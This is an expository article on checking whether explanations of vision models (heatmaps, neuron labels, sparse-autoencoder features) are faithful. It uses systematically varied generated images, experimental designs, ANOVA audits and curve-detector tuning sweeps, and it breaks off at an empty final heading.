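# Testing Explanations of Vision Models with Systematically Varied, Generated Images

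## What explanations of vision models claim, and why chosen examples cannot test them

A vision model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer about it. The network learns from examples, and nobody writes down the rule it uses to get from pixels to an answer. Researchers have therefore developed methods that try to recover part of that rule. Each method produces an explanation, which uses pixels, words, concepts or features to describe what led to the model's response. Explanations can be wrong, and one way to detect this is to generate images in which known properties vary systematically, then check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

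Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. A classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of pixel values x (150,528 of them for a colour image 224 pixels on a side) and computes a score f_c(x) for each class c. Its answer is the class with the highest score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a second list, with one number for each value in x, that divides up the credit for a single score. Laid over the image, these numbers form an attribution map, or heatmap, which assigns each pixel or region a number for its importance to one output.

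Many methods can produce the numbers, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes two common ones. A saliency map takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM instead uses the feature maps of a late layer of the network. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds the maps together with those weights, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse map that can be stretched to the size of the image.

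Other explanations come in words. A network contains units called neurons, each of which responds to an image with an activation, and a researcher can label a neuron with what supposedly activates it. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) derived such labels by contrasting images that drove a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation with images that drove it to at most 20%, then compared the neuron's activations on images of the labelled thing and on other images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features, called latents, from a large dictionary. People label latents in much the same way. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question, can also give its own explanation of its answer.

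### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does, and plausible if it looks sensible to people. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, call these properties correctness and coherence and argue for measuring them separately, because an explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful, even though it looks like a broken explanation. One that highlights the dog's face would look sensible but be wrong. When a heatmap looks odd, inspection alone cannot show whether the fault is in the classifier or the explanation method.

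An explanation can also look plausible without reflecting how the model works. Nauta and colleagues cite a demonstration that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that has no access to the classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers many similar results. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis. Similarly, heatmaps and SAEs can both yield sensible-looking explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Written explanations can be unreliable too. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited the things a model had cited as its reasons and asked the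 question again. Across 120 image-question pairs and several models, they found substantial gaps between the reasons given and the causes of the answer.

### What a few good pictures leave open

The traditional evidence for an explanation method is a row of pictures in which it does well, but someone chose those pictures. When researchers study individual neurons, selection is part of the method. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), they commonly look at the nine images that activate a neuron most, and those nine may reflect only one of several things the neuron responds to. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a network built so that a neuron's top images misrepresent what it usually responds to. Synthesising an ideal image can also mislead. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats an earlier example of a neuron that responds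 to random static, for which a search for the optimal input may end in a plain grey square.

Properties also occur together in photographs, and selecting examples honestly would not solve this problem. If a neuron fires at a bird on a branch, it may respond to the bird or to the branch, and more photographs of birds on branches will not show which. Similarly, a whole classifier can rely on a shortcut, which is a property that predicts the label in the training images but is not what the task is about. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network learned to separate stars from moons and did very well on new images of the same kind, but it was using the shape's position in the picture.

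Photographs also come with no correct explanation to compare a proposed one against. A photograph of a bird has the label "bird", but nobody knows how much the beak contributed to the model's score. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) and *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) both address this problem with synthetic images, where researchers can build in the correct explanation or at least estimate it by changing the image.

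Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence (such as example pictures), 58% applied some quantitative test, and 22% ran a study with human users. The anecdotal share fell during those years. *Position* (2026) reports a newer count, in which 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness and only 11% included user studies. That count used a language model to read the papers and left out human-computer interaction venues, so the two surveys cannot reliably show a trend. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluation in about 0.7% of papers, but it covered a far wider literature and used a keyword search that would miss some studies.

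### Methods that disagree

The lack of a correct answer is more worrying because the methods do not all give the same map. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For an image classifier, they then compared Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference image to the real one, with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The rank correlation between the two methods' orderings of pixels was 0.001, about what two shuffled lists would give.

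LIME and KernelSHAP, which switch whole regions of the image on and off and fit a simple model to the results, agreed with each other at 0.90. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two methods work on the same regions in nearly the same way and could easily share an error.

Attribution methods conflict partly because they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes assumptions, such as what a pixel's importance is relative to (a black, blurred or average image), and that its map is meaningful only given those assumptions. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it does not help a user with two contradictory heatmaps. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve such cases, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule of thumb or "don't know".

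### Deleting pixels

With no correct answer to check a map against, researchers usually test it by damaging the image. They overwrite pixels in order from most to least important according to the map, and record the class score after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a small area is good because the class score should collapse early if the map is faithful. The insertion score is measured by restoring the most important pixels first to an empty image, so a large area is good. This procedure needs no human judge and remains the common test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, ranks methods by insertion area minus deletion area.

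Overwriting pixels can produce an off-distribution image, unlike anything the model saw in training. A photograph peppered with black patches is one example. The model's response to such an image may be erratic, so a fall in the score combines the effect of losing information with the effect of an unfamiliar image. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024; posted December 2025) measured how far each damaged image lay from ordinary ones in the model's own feature space. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images well off the distribution. Deletion collected most of its score earlier, on images that were still fairly normal.

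Deletion has a different weakness in that its ranking of attribution methods depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with the same classifier, varying only the replacement. They tried eleven replacements, including zeros, noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed enough between them that a researcher could favour a method by choosing the replacement.

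Picard and colleagues also showed that the best map depends on how pixels are altered even for the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero removes xᵢwᵢ from the score, so the best map orders pixels by that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 shifts the score by half of wᵢ on average, whatever the pixel's value, so only the weights matter. Suppose a dim pixel has value 0.2 and weight 3, and a bright one has value 1 and weight 1. Setting them to zero changes the score more for the bright pixel (1.0 against 0.6), while adding noise changes it more for the dim one (1.5 against 0.5). Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are optimal under noise. Strictly, noise that only brightens pixels raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the reverse order gets the lowest deletion score,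 but the best order still depends on how the pixels are altered.

Picard and colleagues found that the more information a standard filling removed, the stranger the image became. Filling the hole with a generative model keeps the image realistic but can put the evidence back. For the husky classifier, the most important pixels are snow, and the generative model replaces them with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose using an image optimised so that the classifier's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. This gives a better balance between removing information and keeping the image realistic, but the optimised image differs for every classifier.

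The choice of filling can greatly affect the results, as a medical example shows. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heatmaps for a breast MRI classifier. With black patches as the filling, the class-specific methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random map scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished them from chance. When the researchers instead removed patches from the network's internal computation, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random map 0.512, even though the maps were the same. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on three classes, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better models. This kind of removal also needs a transformer, an architecture that handles an image as separate patches. Elsewhere, the current practice is to average scores over several fillings, as *Learn to Rank* (2026)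 does with black, mean-colour and blurred ones, but the result still depends on a debatable choice of fillings.

### Circles and squares

Generated images allow a different kind of test. Suppose somebody trains a classifier only on red circles and blue squares, labelled "circle" and "square", and it makes no mistakes. A researcher explains that it uses the outline. More images like the training set cannot test this explanation, because a classifier that used colour would give the same answers. Images of blue circles and red squares can test it, because a classifier that used the outline would label them differently from one that used colour.

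| Image | In the training set? | Answer if it goes by outline | Answer if it goes by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | circle | circle |
| Blue square | yes | square | square |
| Blue circle | no | circle | square |
| Red square | no | square | circle |

The four images form a small sweep, a set of generated images in which chosen factors (here colour and outline) vary over planned levels (red and blue, circle and square) while everything else stays fixed or balanced. Without that control, all the circles could sit on the left, and location could be mistaken for outline, as it was with the stars and moons.

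The classifier's scores give more detail than its answers. Suppose the score for "circle" is 0.9 for the red circle, 0.8 for the red square, 0.2 for the blue circle and 0.1 for the blue square. Changing the outline moves the score by 0.1, and changing the colour moves it by 0.7. The outline explanation is then partly right but misses the larger effect of colour. Blue circles are off-distribution too, since the classifier was not trained on any, but they are much less so than a photograph full of holes, because the shape is whole and its colour and outline are both familiar.

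A heatmap for the same classifier lights up the circle and leaves the background dark. This fits the outline and colour explanations equally well, because the circle's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. *CRAFT* (2022) makes the general complaint that heatmaps reveal "where" a model looks but not the "what". Even a heatmap that lit up only the circle's edge would not show that the classifier uses shape, because some methods readily produce edges. People may still read heatmaps as evidence for shape. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned features such as legs and outline more often, and colour and background less often, than participants who did not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models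 to depend on planted shortcuts. They found that explanations were poor at exposing a shortcut the user did not already suspect, especially one with no visible location, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also point to a shortcut the model did not use.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a version of the circle-and-square experiment. They trained three types of network to sort simple drawn shapes into three classes, using images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each indicated the correct class. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these properties and computed how often the answers matched the class each property indicated. Answers matched colour nearly 100% of the time for all three types. For two types, they matched each of the other properties about a third of the time, which is the rate for a network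 that uses only colour to choose among three classes. The third type, a ResNet, also relied slightly on size, shape and orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied most on size.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity varied together. The networks relied most on ethnicity, but the three properties together could not explain their perfect accuracy on images like the training set. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled, which cannot be found by varying only the three labelled cues.

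## Generating the images: factors, levels and experimental designs

The circle-and-square test requires a blue circle that differs from the red one only in colour. A generator G is a program or model that can make such images. It computes an image x = G(z) from a list z = (z₁, …, z_k) of levels, one for each of k factors. For the shapes, z might be (circle, blue, large). An intervention means changing one entry, such as blue to red, and running G again. If only the colour changes in the new image, any difference in the classifier's response comes from the colour.

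Generators that keep the other factors exactly fixed tend to produce images that look nothing like photographs, while those that produce convincing photographs tend to change more than the researcher asked for. *PUG* (2023), which introduced a family of rendered datasets from Meta, treats this trade-off between realism and control as inherent. Realism doesn't matter if researchers train the classifier on images from the same generator, as Scimeca and colleagues did with their shapes, but the results are then about a classifier that nobody uses for anything else.

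### Drawing, pasting, rendering and editing

The most exact generators draw the image with a few lines of code. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) draws a white square, ellipse or heart at a chosen scale, orientation and position, and the picture contains nothing else that could change. The researcher still has to decide what it means to hold a factor constant. A square as wide as a circle covers 27% more area, so a sweep that fixes width across shapes also changes area, and a classifier that only counted white pixels would seem to recognise shape.

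Another approach is to paste a cut-out object onto a photograph, as Yang and Kim (2019) did for their BAM dataset. The researcher can put any object on any background and show each combination equally often. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) argue that the results look artificial, and that a dog in a bamboo forest might confuse people in a user study. The cut-out also keeps its original lighting and viewpoint, so the researcher can vary little besides the object, its location and the background.

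A 3D renderer computes the image from a model of a scene, so the researcher can also turn the object, move the camera or change the light. Schuessler and colleagues used Blender to render two abstract animals made of eight blocks, with separate settings for colour, block shape, bend, rotation and position. *PUG* used Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to put 3D animals in detailed surroundings. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background caused the error. The drawbacks of rendering are that somebody has to build or buy every object and background, and that the images still differ from photographs.

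Text-guided editing uses a generative model to change a real photograph according to a written instruction. It gives the most realistic images but the weakest control. In 2023, *PUG* avoided generative models partly because they often ignored parts of the prompt. Editing models have improved since, but they still change things the instruction didn't mention. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) reports a trade-off between making the requested change and preserving everything else. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that text control cannot reliably turn numbers into gradual visual changes. This is especially a problem for sweeps. A renderer can make a ball 10%, 20% and 30% larger, but an editing model may not produce three evenly spaced sizes.

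*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) checks each edit before using it. Software outlines the target object, aligns the edited image with the original and counts the changed pixels. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. The researchers retry each failed edit once. About a fifth then pass, and the researchers exclude the rest. On 128 edits, the check agreed with one human judge 90% of the time and with another 95%, while the judges agreed with each other 87% of the time. Switching between two image editors changed the tested model's average score by only about 0.01.

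This check is reasonable, but it leaves 30% of the background uncontrolled, which is a lot, and the classifier may respond to changes too small to fail the test. Excluding images that fail can also unbalance a sweep, because some levels are harder to produce than others.

### Choosing the combinations

The researcher also has to choose which lists z to give the generator. The simplest plan changes one factor at a time from a single starting image. dSprites has 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis, so this plan takes 1 + 2 + 5 + 39 + 31 + 31 = 109 images. Each comparison is easy to interpret, but it holds only for that starting image. If orientation matters only for small hearts and the researcher starts from a large square, the images won't show this effect.

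A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Matthey and colleagues generated each combination in dSprites exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The animal dataset in *PUG* crosses 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, for 215,040 images. Each level of a factor appears equally often with every combination of the other factors, so averaging over the others gives the factor's main effect, which is the average change in the response when that factor changes level. The design also shows interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The number of images multiplies with every new factor, so adding ten colours to dSprites would take it past seven million images.

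A random design draws a level for each factor independently, for as many images as the researcher can generate. Schuessler and colleagues sample their settings at random, which suits properties such as rotation that have no natural list of levels. They can also introduce a shortcut by drawing rotations from a different range for each animal. The disadvantage of a random design is that factors will correlate by chance, typically by about 1/√n across n images. This correlation is about 0.2 for 25 images, which could easily mislead a researcher, and 0.014 for 5,000.

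A fractional factorial design keeps a carefully chosen subset of the combinations in the full design. Box and Hunter (1961) gave an early account of such designs for two-level factors in *The 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*. If outline, colour and size each have two levels, the full design has 2³ = 8 images. We can halve it by coding the levels as +1 and −1, listing the four combinations of outline and colour, and setting size in each to the product of the outline and colour levels.

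| Image | Outline | Colour | Size (outline × colour) | Score for "circle" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large blue square | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Small blue circle | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Small red square | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Large red circle | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The scores come from the earlier classifier that relies mostly on colour, assumed here to ignore size. The loss measures error and is calculated here as one minus the score for the correct answer (the two scores add up to 1). A mismatch between colour and outline raises the loss, and in these four images the mismatched shapes are always small. As a result, the average loss is 0.8 for small shapes and 0.1 for large ones, which makes size look decisive even though the classifier ignores it.

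The design mixes up the main effect of size with the interaction between outline and colour, which statisticians call confounding. According to *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, in NIST's statistics handbook, an estimate of the third factor's effect c₃ (here, size) is really an estimate of c₃ + c₁₂, where c₁₂ is the interaction between the other two factors. The design is still useful if c₁₂ is small. That assumption is often sensible in a factory, but poor when the experimenter is looking for shortcuts a model uses.

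### An audit by analysis of variance

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes using designed sweeps to find out what a vision model gets wrong and then generating training images to fix it. The sweep supplies images with known levels, and the researcher computes the model's loss on each one. A one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) then groups the losses by the levels of one factor and computes

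F = (variance between groups) / (variance within groups).

The numerator of F measures how much the average loss differs between levels, and the denominator measures how much the loss varies among images at the same level. F is close to 1 if the factor makes no difference. The analysis runs once per factor, with a correction for testing several factors.

Sarkar distinguishes coverage gaps, where the model does badly at levels that were rare or missing in training, from shortcuts, where the loss depends on a factor irrelevant to the task. In the first experiment, a small network learned to classify the dSprites shapes from 30,000 images with two planted problems. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and only 5 of the 40 orientations appeared. The audit used 5,000 separate images from a balanced pool.

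| Factor | Planted problem | F before correction | F after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | none (this is the task) | 219.7 | 8.3 |
| Scale | none | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Orientation | 35 of 40 levels missing | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Horizontal position | predicts shape perfectly | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The network's accuracy on new balanced images was 49.9%. Further training on images chosen to fix the diagnosed problems raised it to 79.0%. Sarkar also tried adding a penalty for responding differently to two images that differ only in the shortcut factor, and accuracy was then 75.1%.

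However, the same number of images sampled at random from the full range gave 82.4%, and a variant called domain randomisation gave 85.1%. Sarkar calls both "oracle" references because they draw on the full balanced data. But anyone who has the generator can also sample the full range, so here the diagnosis explained the failure without leading to a better remedy.

In the second experiment, a network labelled every pixel in drawn scenes. The 500 training scenes varied the material of the objects and kept the other five factors fixed. On 400 balanced scenes, background complexity had the largest F value (89.8), followed by light intensity (10.3), occlusion (5.9) and light direction (5.8). Camera angle and material were not significant. Correction raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.948 to 0.998, or to 0.9995 without the penalty. Random images again did at least as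 well, at 1.000.

The background never varied in training, so it could not have predicted any label. Sarkar classes it as a shortcut, but it seems more natural to say that the network had never seen a complex background.

After the correction, F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, and F for light intensity rose from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar suggests that suppressing some irrelevant factors frees capacity in the network, which then goes to other irrelevant factors. This may be right, but the F values do not show that camera angle had become a practical problem. F is a ratio, so once a network makes almost no errors, even a tiny difference between camera angles can produce a huge F.

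### Eight images are too few

Sarkar justifies the method by the small number of images it needs. For five factors with two levels each, eight images are supposed to be enough to estimate every main effect free of confounding. The design starts with all eight combinations of factors A, B and C, then sets D = AB and E = AC. Sarkar describes it as resolution IV, which would mean that no main effect is confounded with a two-factor interaction.

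The design with D = AB and E = AC has resolution III. NIST's *Constructing the 2^(3-1) half-fraction design* and the handbook pages that follow it explain how to check this. Any column of +1s and −1s multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I, so multiplying both sides of D = AB by D gives I = ABD. Likewise, E = AC gives I = ACE. ABD and ACE are called "words", and multiplying them gives a third word, BCDE. The resolution is the length of the shortest word, which here is three. The main effect of A is therefore confounded with the interaction of B and D and with that of C and E.

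This matches published tables. NIST's *Tabulated Designs* gives resolution III for five factors in eight runs, and *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*, a textbook appendix, lists the same design with no clear effects. Sixteen images would be enough for resolution V, which separates main effects and two-factor interactions from one another.

Two levels per factor would also have suited this problem poorly. Sarkar maps the two levels to the lowest and highest quarters of each factor's range, so the sweep would have left out positions in the middle of the picture, where all the training ellipses were.

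None of this affected the reported results, because the audits used 5,000 and 400 balanced images instead. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that an eight-image audit works.

### Why a perfect shortcut got an F of 2.1

The more serious problem is in the analysis. Horizontal position predicted shape perfectly in training, yet its F was only 2.1. Vertical position had no planted bias, but its F was 1.5 and the audit also flagged it as significant. With 5,000 images and one group per level, these F values mean horizontal position accounts for about 1.3% of the variation in loss and vertical position for 0.9%, compared with 27% for orientation. A factor with 32 levels and no effect would account for about 0.6% by chance.

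In the colour example, the classifier relies heavily on colour, but its average loss is the same for both colours. The loss is 0.1 for the red circle and 0.8 for the red square, an average of 0.45. For the blue circle and blue square it is 0.8 and 0.1, which also averages 0.45. Similarly, a network that used only position would call everything on the left a square, everything in the middle an ellipse and everything on the right a heart. It would classify a third of the images correctly at each position, so its average loss would hardly depend on position.

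On balanced images, the shortcut is an interaction between shape and position, and a one-way analysis averages it away. The network did not rely entirely on position, since it scored 49.9% rather than 33%, but whatever use it made of position would mostly cancel in the same way. The missing orientations were easy to detect because an unfamiliar orientation can raise the loss for every shape, which gives a main effect. Sarkar acknowledges that one-way ANOVA captures only main effects and that settings with many interactions may need more, and a shortcut of this kind is already such a setting.

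The two obvious fixes can both use the existing images. The first is a two-way analysis of shape and horizontal position. These factors have 3 × 32 = 96 combinations, so a balanced set of 5,000 images has about 52 images for each combination. The second is to analyse the score for one class instead of the loss. In the colour example, the average score for "circle" is 0.85 for red shapes and 0.15 for blue ones, so the reliance on colour shows up as a large main effect.

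Sarkar audits models and does not evaluate any explanation method, but a profile of how strongly each factor affects a model could serve as the reference that an explanation has to match. If the profile ranks position well above scale and an explanation ranks them the other way round, the explanation is wrong about that model, at least over the levels in the sweep. The published F values would be a poor reference, however, because they rank horizontal position below scale. An explanation that correctly named horizontal position as the shortcut would therefore score worse. Comparing heatmaps with such a profile would also require translating them into factors first.

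### When one factor leaks into another

The generator also limits how good a profile can be. In a third experiment, Sarkar compared two programs that draw coloured shapes in a clean, rough or sketchy style. The factors were independent in one program, but in the other, style also changed size, making rough shapes 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. A medium shape, nominally 12 pixels, therefore measured 15.6 pixels in the rough style, almost the same as a large clean one at 16.

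With the leak, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect a faulty generator. But the comparison needed a perfect generator as a reference, and a researcher who had one would not use a faulty one. Without that reference, an F of 7.1 for style would look like a fact about the model. F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, nearly as large a change as the one for style, although the leak did not involve shape. Measuring the shapes in the images would have been a simpler and more reliable way to find the leak.

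Leaks are harder to measure in generators that learn from photographs, because many properties occur together in photographs. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes editing methods that push an image across a classifier's decision boundary. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, these edits mix correlated properties, so a single edit can change hair colour, gender and makeup at once. The paper's own method moves along one learned concept at a time and adapts the size of each step, because small fixed steps barely changed the image and large ones made it unrealistic.

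A researcher who treated the mixed edits as a sweep of hair colour alone would attribute the effects of makeup to hair colour. No later analysis could separate the two effects, because hair colour and makeup always change together in these images.

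## Sweeping the input to a single neuron: tuning curves and curve detectors

A few lines of drawing code are enough to test some explanations, such as the claim that a particular neuron detects a particular simple shape. A program can draw the shape at every size and angle, and the neuron outputs one number for each drawing. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long shown animals simple patterns while recording from single cells.

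*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes the classical way to measure a neuron's tuning curve. The experimenter shows spots of light, moving bars or gratings (patterns of evenly spaced stripes), varies one or two properties, and plots the cell's response against each property to get a tuning curve. A flat curve means the response doesn't depend on the property, while a peak means the cell is selective for the level at the peak. Some retinal cells, for example, respond strongly to movement in one direction and hardly at all to movement in the opposite direction.

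Tuning curves are much better for testing an explanation than for finding one, because the experimenter has to guess which property to vary before measuring one. A cell that responded only to faces would have a flat tuning curve for the orientation of a grating, and nothing in the curve would suggest faces. Virgili and Marre add that cell types that respond alike to simple patterns can respond differently to natural scenes.

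In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018), Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair applied the method to AlexNet, an image classifier. They used simple two-tone shapes from their group's earlier experiments on V4, an area of the primate visual cortex. They had developed a five-parameter model of how V4 neurons respond to the curvature of a shape's boundary, and it also described some of AlexNet's units well.

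The shapes looked nothing like the photographs AlexNet had learned from, and in deep layers they could drive a unit over only a small part of its response range. Even so, many units had similar shape preferences in photographs. Other units' responses to the drawn shapes had no apparent relation to their responses to photographs. Pospisil and colleagues also moved the shapes around and found that the network's units matched V4 neurons' tolerance to changes in position only after extensive training. This corrected a common assumption, which the paper's reviewers had argued for, that this kind of network tolerates such changes by design.

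### Drawing curves for InceptionV1

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) analysed a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They had first investigated these neurons in 2020, when they claimed that ten neurons in layer 3b detect curves, each at its own orientation. They meant that each neuron responds to the curve itself rather than to something that often accompanies curves. They also meant that the neuron still responds when the curve's radius, brightness or colour changes, and that it has no other important function.

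They began by rotating photographs that contained curves. Each neuron's response formed a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's grew. In the two layers before layer 3b, the tuning curves of curve neurons also had a second, weaker bump 180 degrees from the first, which had disappeared by 3b.

Few properties of a photograph other than its rotation can be changed without altering the rest of the image, so the researchers wrote a program that draws curves with a given orientation and curvature (the inverse of the radius). They varied both across their full range and plotted one neuron's responses as a coloured grid, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other. Each point in the grid represents a whole drawing, rather than part of one image as in an attribution map.

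Most of the detailed work concerned neuron 3b:379. Some drawings activated it by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the photographs. These drawings had nearly the same orientation and curvature as the image the researchers had synthesised to maximise the neuron's activation. A bare curve is therefore enough to activate it. Photographs alone could have suggested that the neuron needs more than a curve, because many of those that activate it most show clocks.

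The active region of the grid was a triangle because the neuron responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. The researchers explain that a tight arc contains many orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. They also drew the curves filled in and in different colours, which confirmed that the neurons tolerate these changes.

The neurons respond to such a wide range of radii that they respond partly to straight edges, so they might instead be detecting any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles, which are pairs of straight lines that meet at a corner. The neuron responded along two narrow bands in the grid, one for each side of the angle, where that side ran in the direction of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, because the angle looked most like the curve there.

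The researchers then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from sharp angles to smooth arcs, and repeated the sweep for each shape. The neuron's strongest response rose with every step towards an arc. This is probably the most convincing experiment in the study, because it varies exactly the property on which the two explanations differ.

### Eight hundred photographs

The drawings cannot show that the neuron responds only to curves. A neuron that also responded to dogs' ears would produce the same grid, because the program never draws a dog's ear.

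Nick Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 photographs that covered the whole activation range of neuron 3b:379, without seeing how strongly each one had activated it. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves (too flat, for instance), curves at least 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, and images with no curve. The categories matched the activations well, and nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly were curves.

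Many images activated the neuron even though Cammarata had seen no suitable curve in them. For these images, the researchers visualised what the previous layer had contributed to the neuron, and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The curves may be real, but the visualisation isn't an independent check. The neuron fires when its inputs add up to a curve, so a picture of those inputs would tend to look like a curve even if the image contained none.

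The neuron fires on about 11% of image patches, usually weakly, so the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. The researchers regard this figure as conservative and attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. However, 45% is a large remainder for a neuron that supposedly detects only curves, and the drawings cannot show what is in it.

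The sweep of drawings shows that a curve causes the neuron's response and how the response depends on the curve's shape. A researcher with only the photographs might have concluded that the neuron detects clocks. But the photographs also show what else activates the neuron and how often, which the drawings alone would not have revealed.

### From a grid to a score

A grid is easy to judge by eye, but comparing explanations takes a number. The explanation has to predict a response pᵢ for every drawing i, and the researcher correlates these predictions with the measured responses aᵢ:

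r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means predictions and responses rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Pospisil and colleagues report correlations for their five-parameter model. They had to consider how noise in recordings of V4 neurons would lower the scores, whereas a trained network normally gives the same response to the same image each time.

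One explanation is that a neuron detects curves at a certain orientation, and the other is that it detects any edge at that orientation.

| Drawing | Degrees from preferred orientation | Predicted by "curve" | Predicted by "edge" | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Arc | 45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Arc | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Straight line | 45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
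| Straight line | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve explanation scores 0.91 and the edge explanation 0.79. If the sweep contained only the three arcs, both would score 0.99, because they make the same predictions for arcs. A high score is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the sweep includes images for which a plausible rival explanation would make wrong predictions.

The score also depends on how many easy images the sweep contains. If the researcher adds six drawings for which both explanations correctly predict a response of 0, the scores rise to 0.92 and 0.85 and the gap between them shrinks by about a third, although neither explanation has improved. Correlation also ignores scale, so an explanation that predicts responses of 1 and 2 gets the same score as one that predicts 100 and 200.

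*Curve Circuits* tested a more demanding kind of prediction. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from InceptionV1's weights how the network builds a curve detector from simpler neurons. They then built an artificial version by hand, following the same ideas, and showed both versions the same drawn curves. The hand-built neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

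This is a good test because nobody can build a working neuron from a vague explanation. But similar responses do not guarantee a similar mechanism. Virgili and Marre describe a deep network that predicted how retinal cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular sequence. Its creators inferred from its parts which cells might produce the response, but later work found that a different type of cell was the key component. The risk of such a mistake is smaller for the curve neurons, because the researchers started from the actual weights. Agreement on drawn curves still does not show how well the two versions would agree on photographs.

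### What the drawings missed

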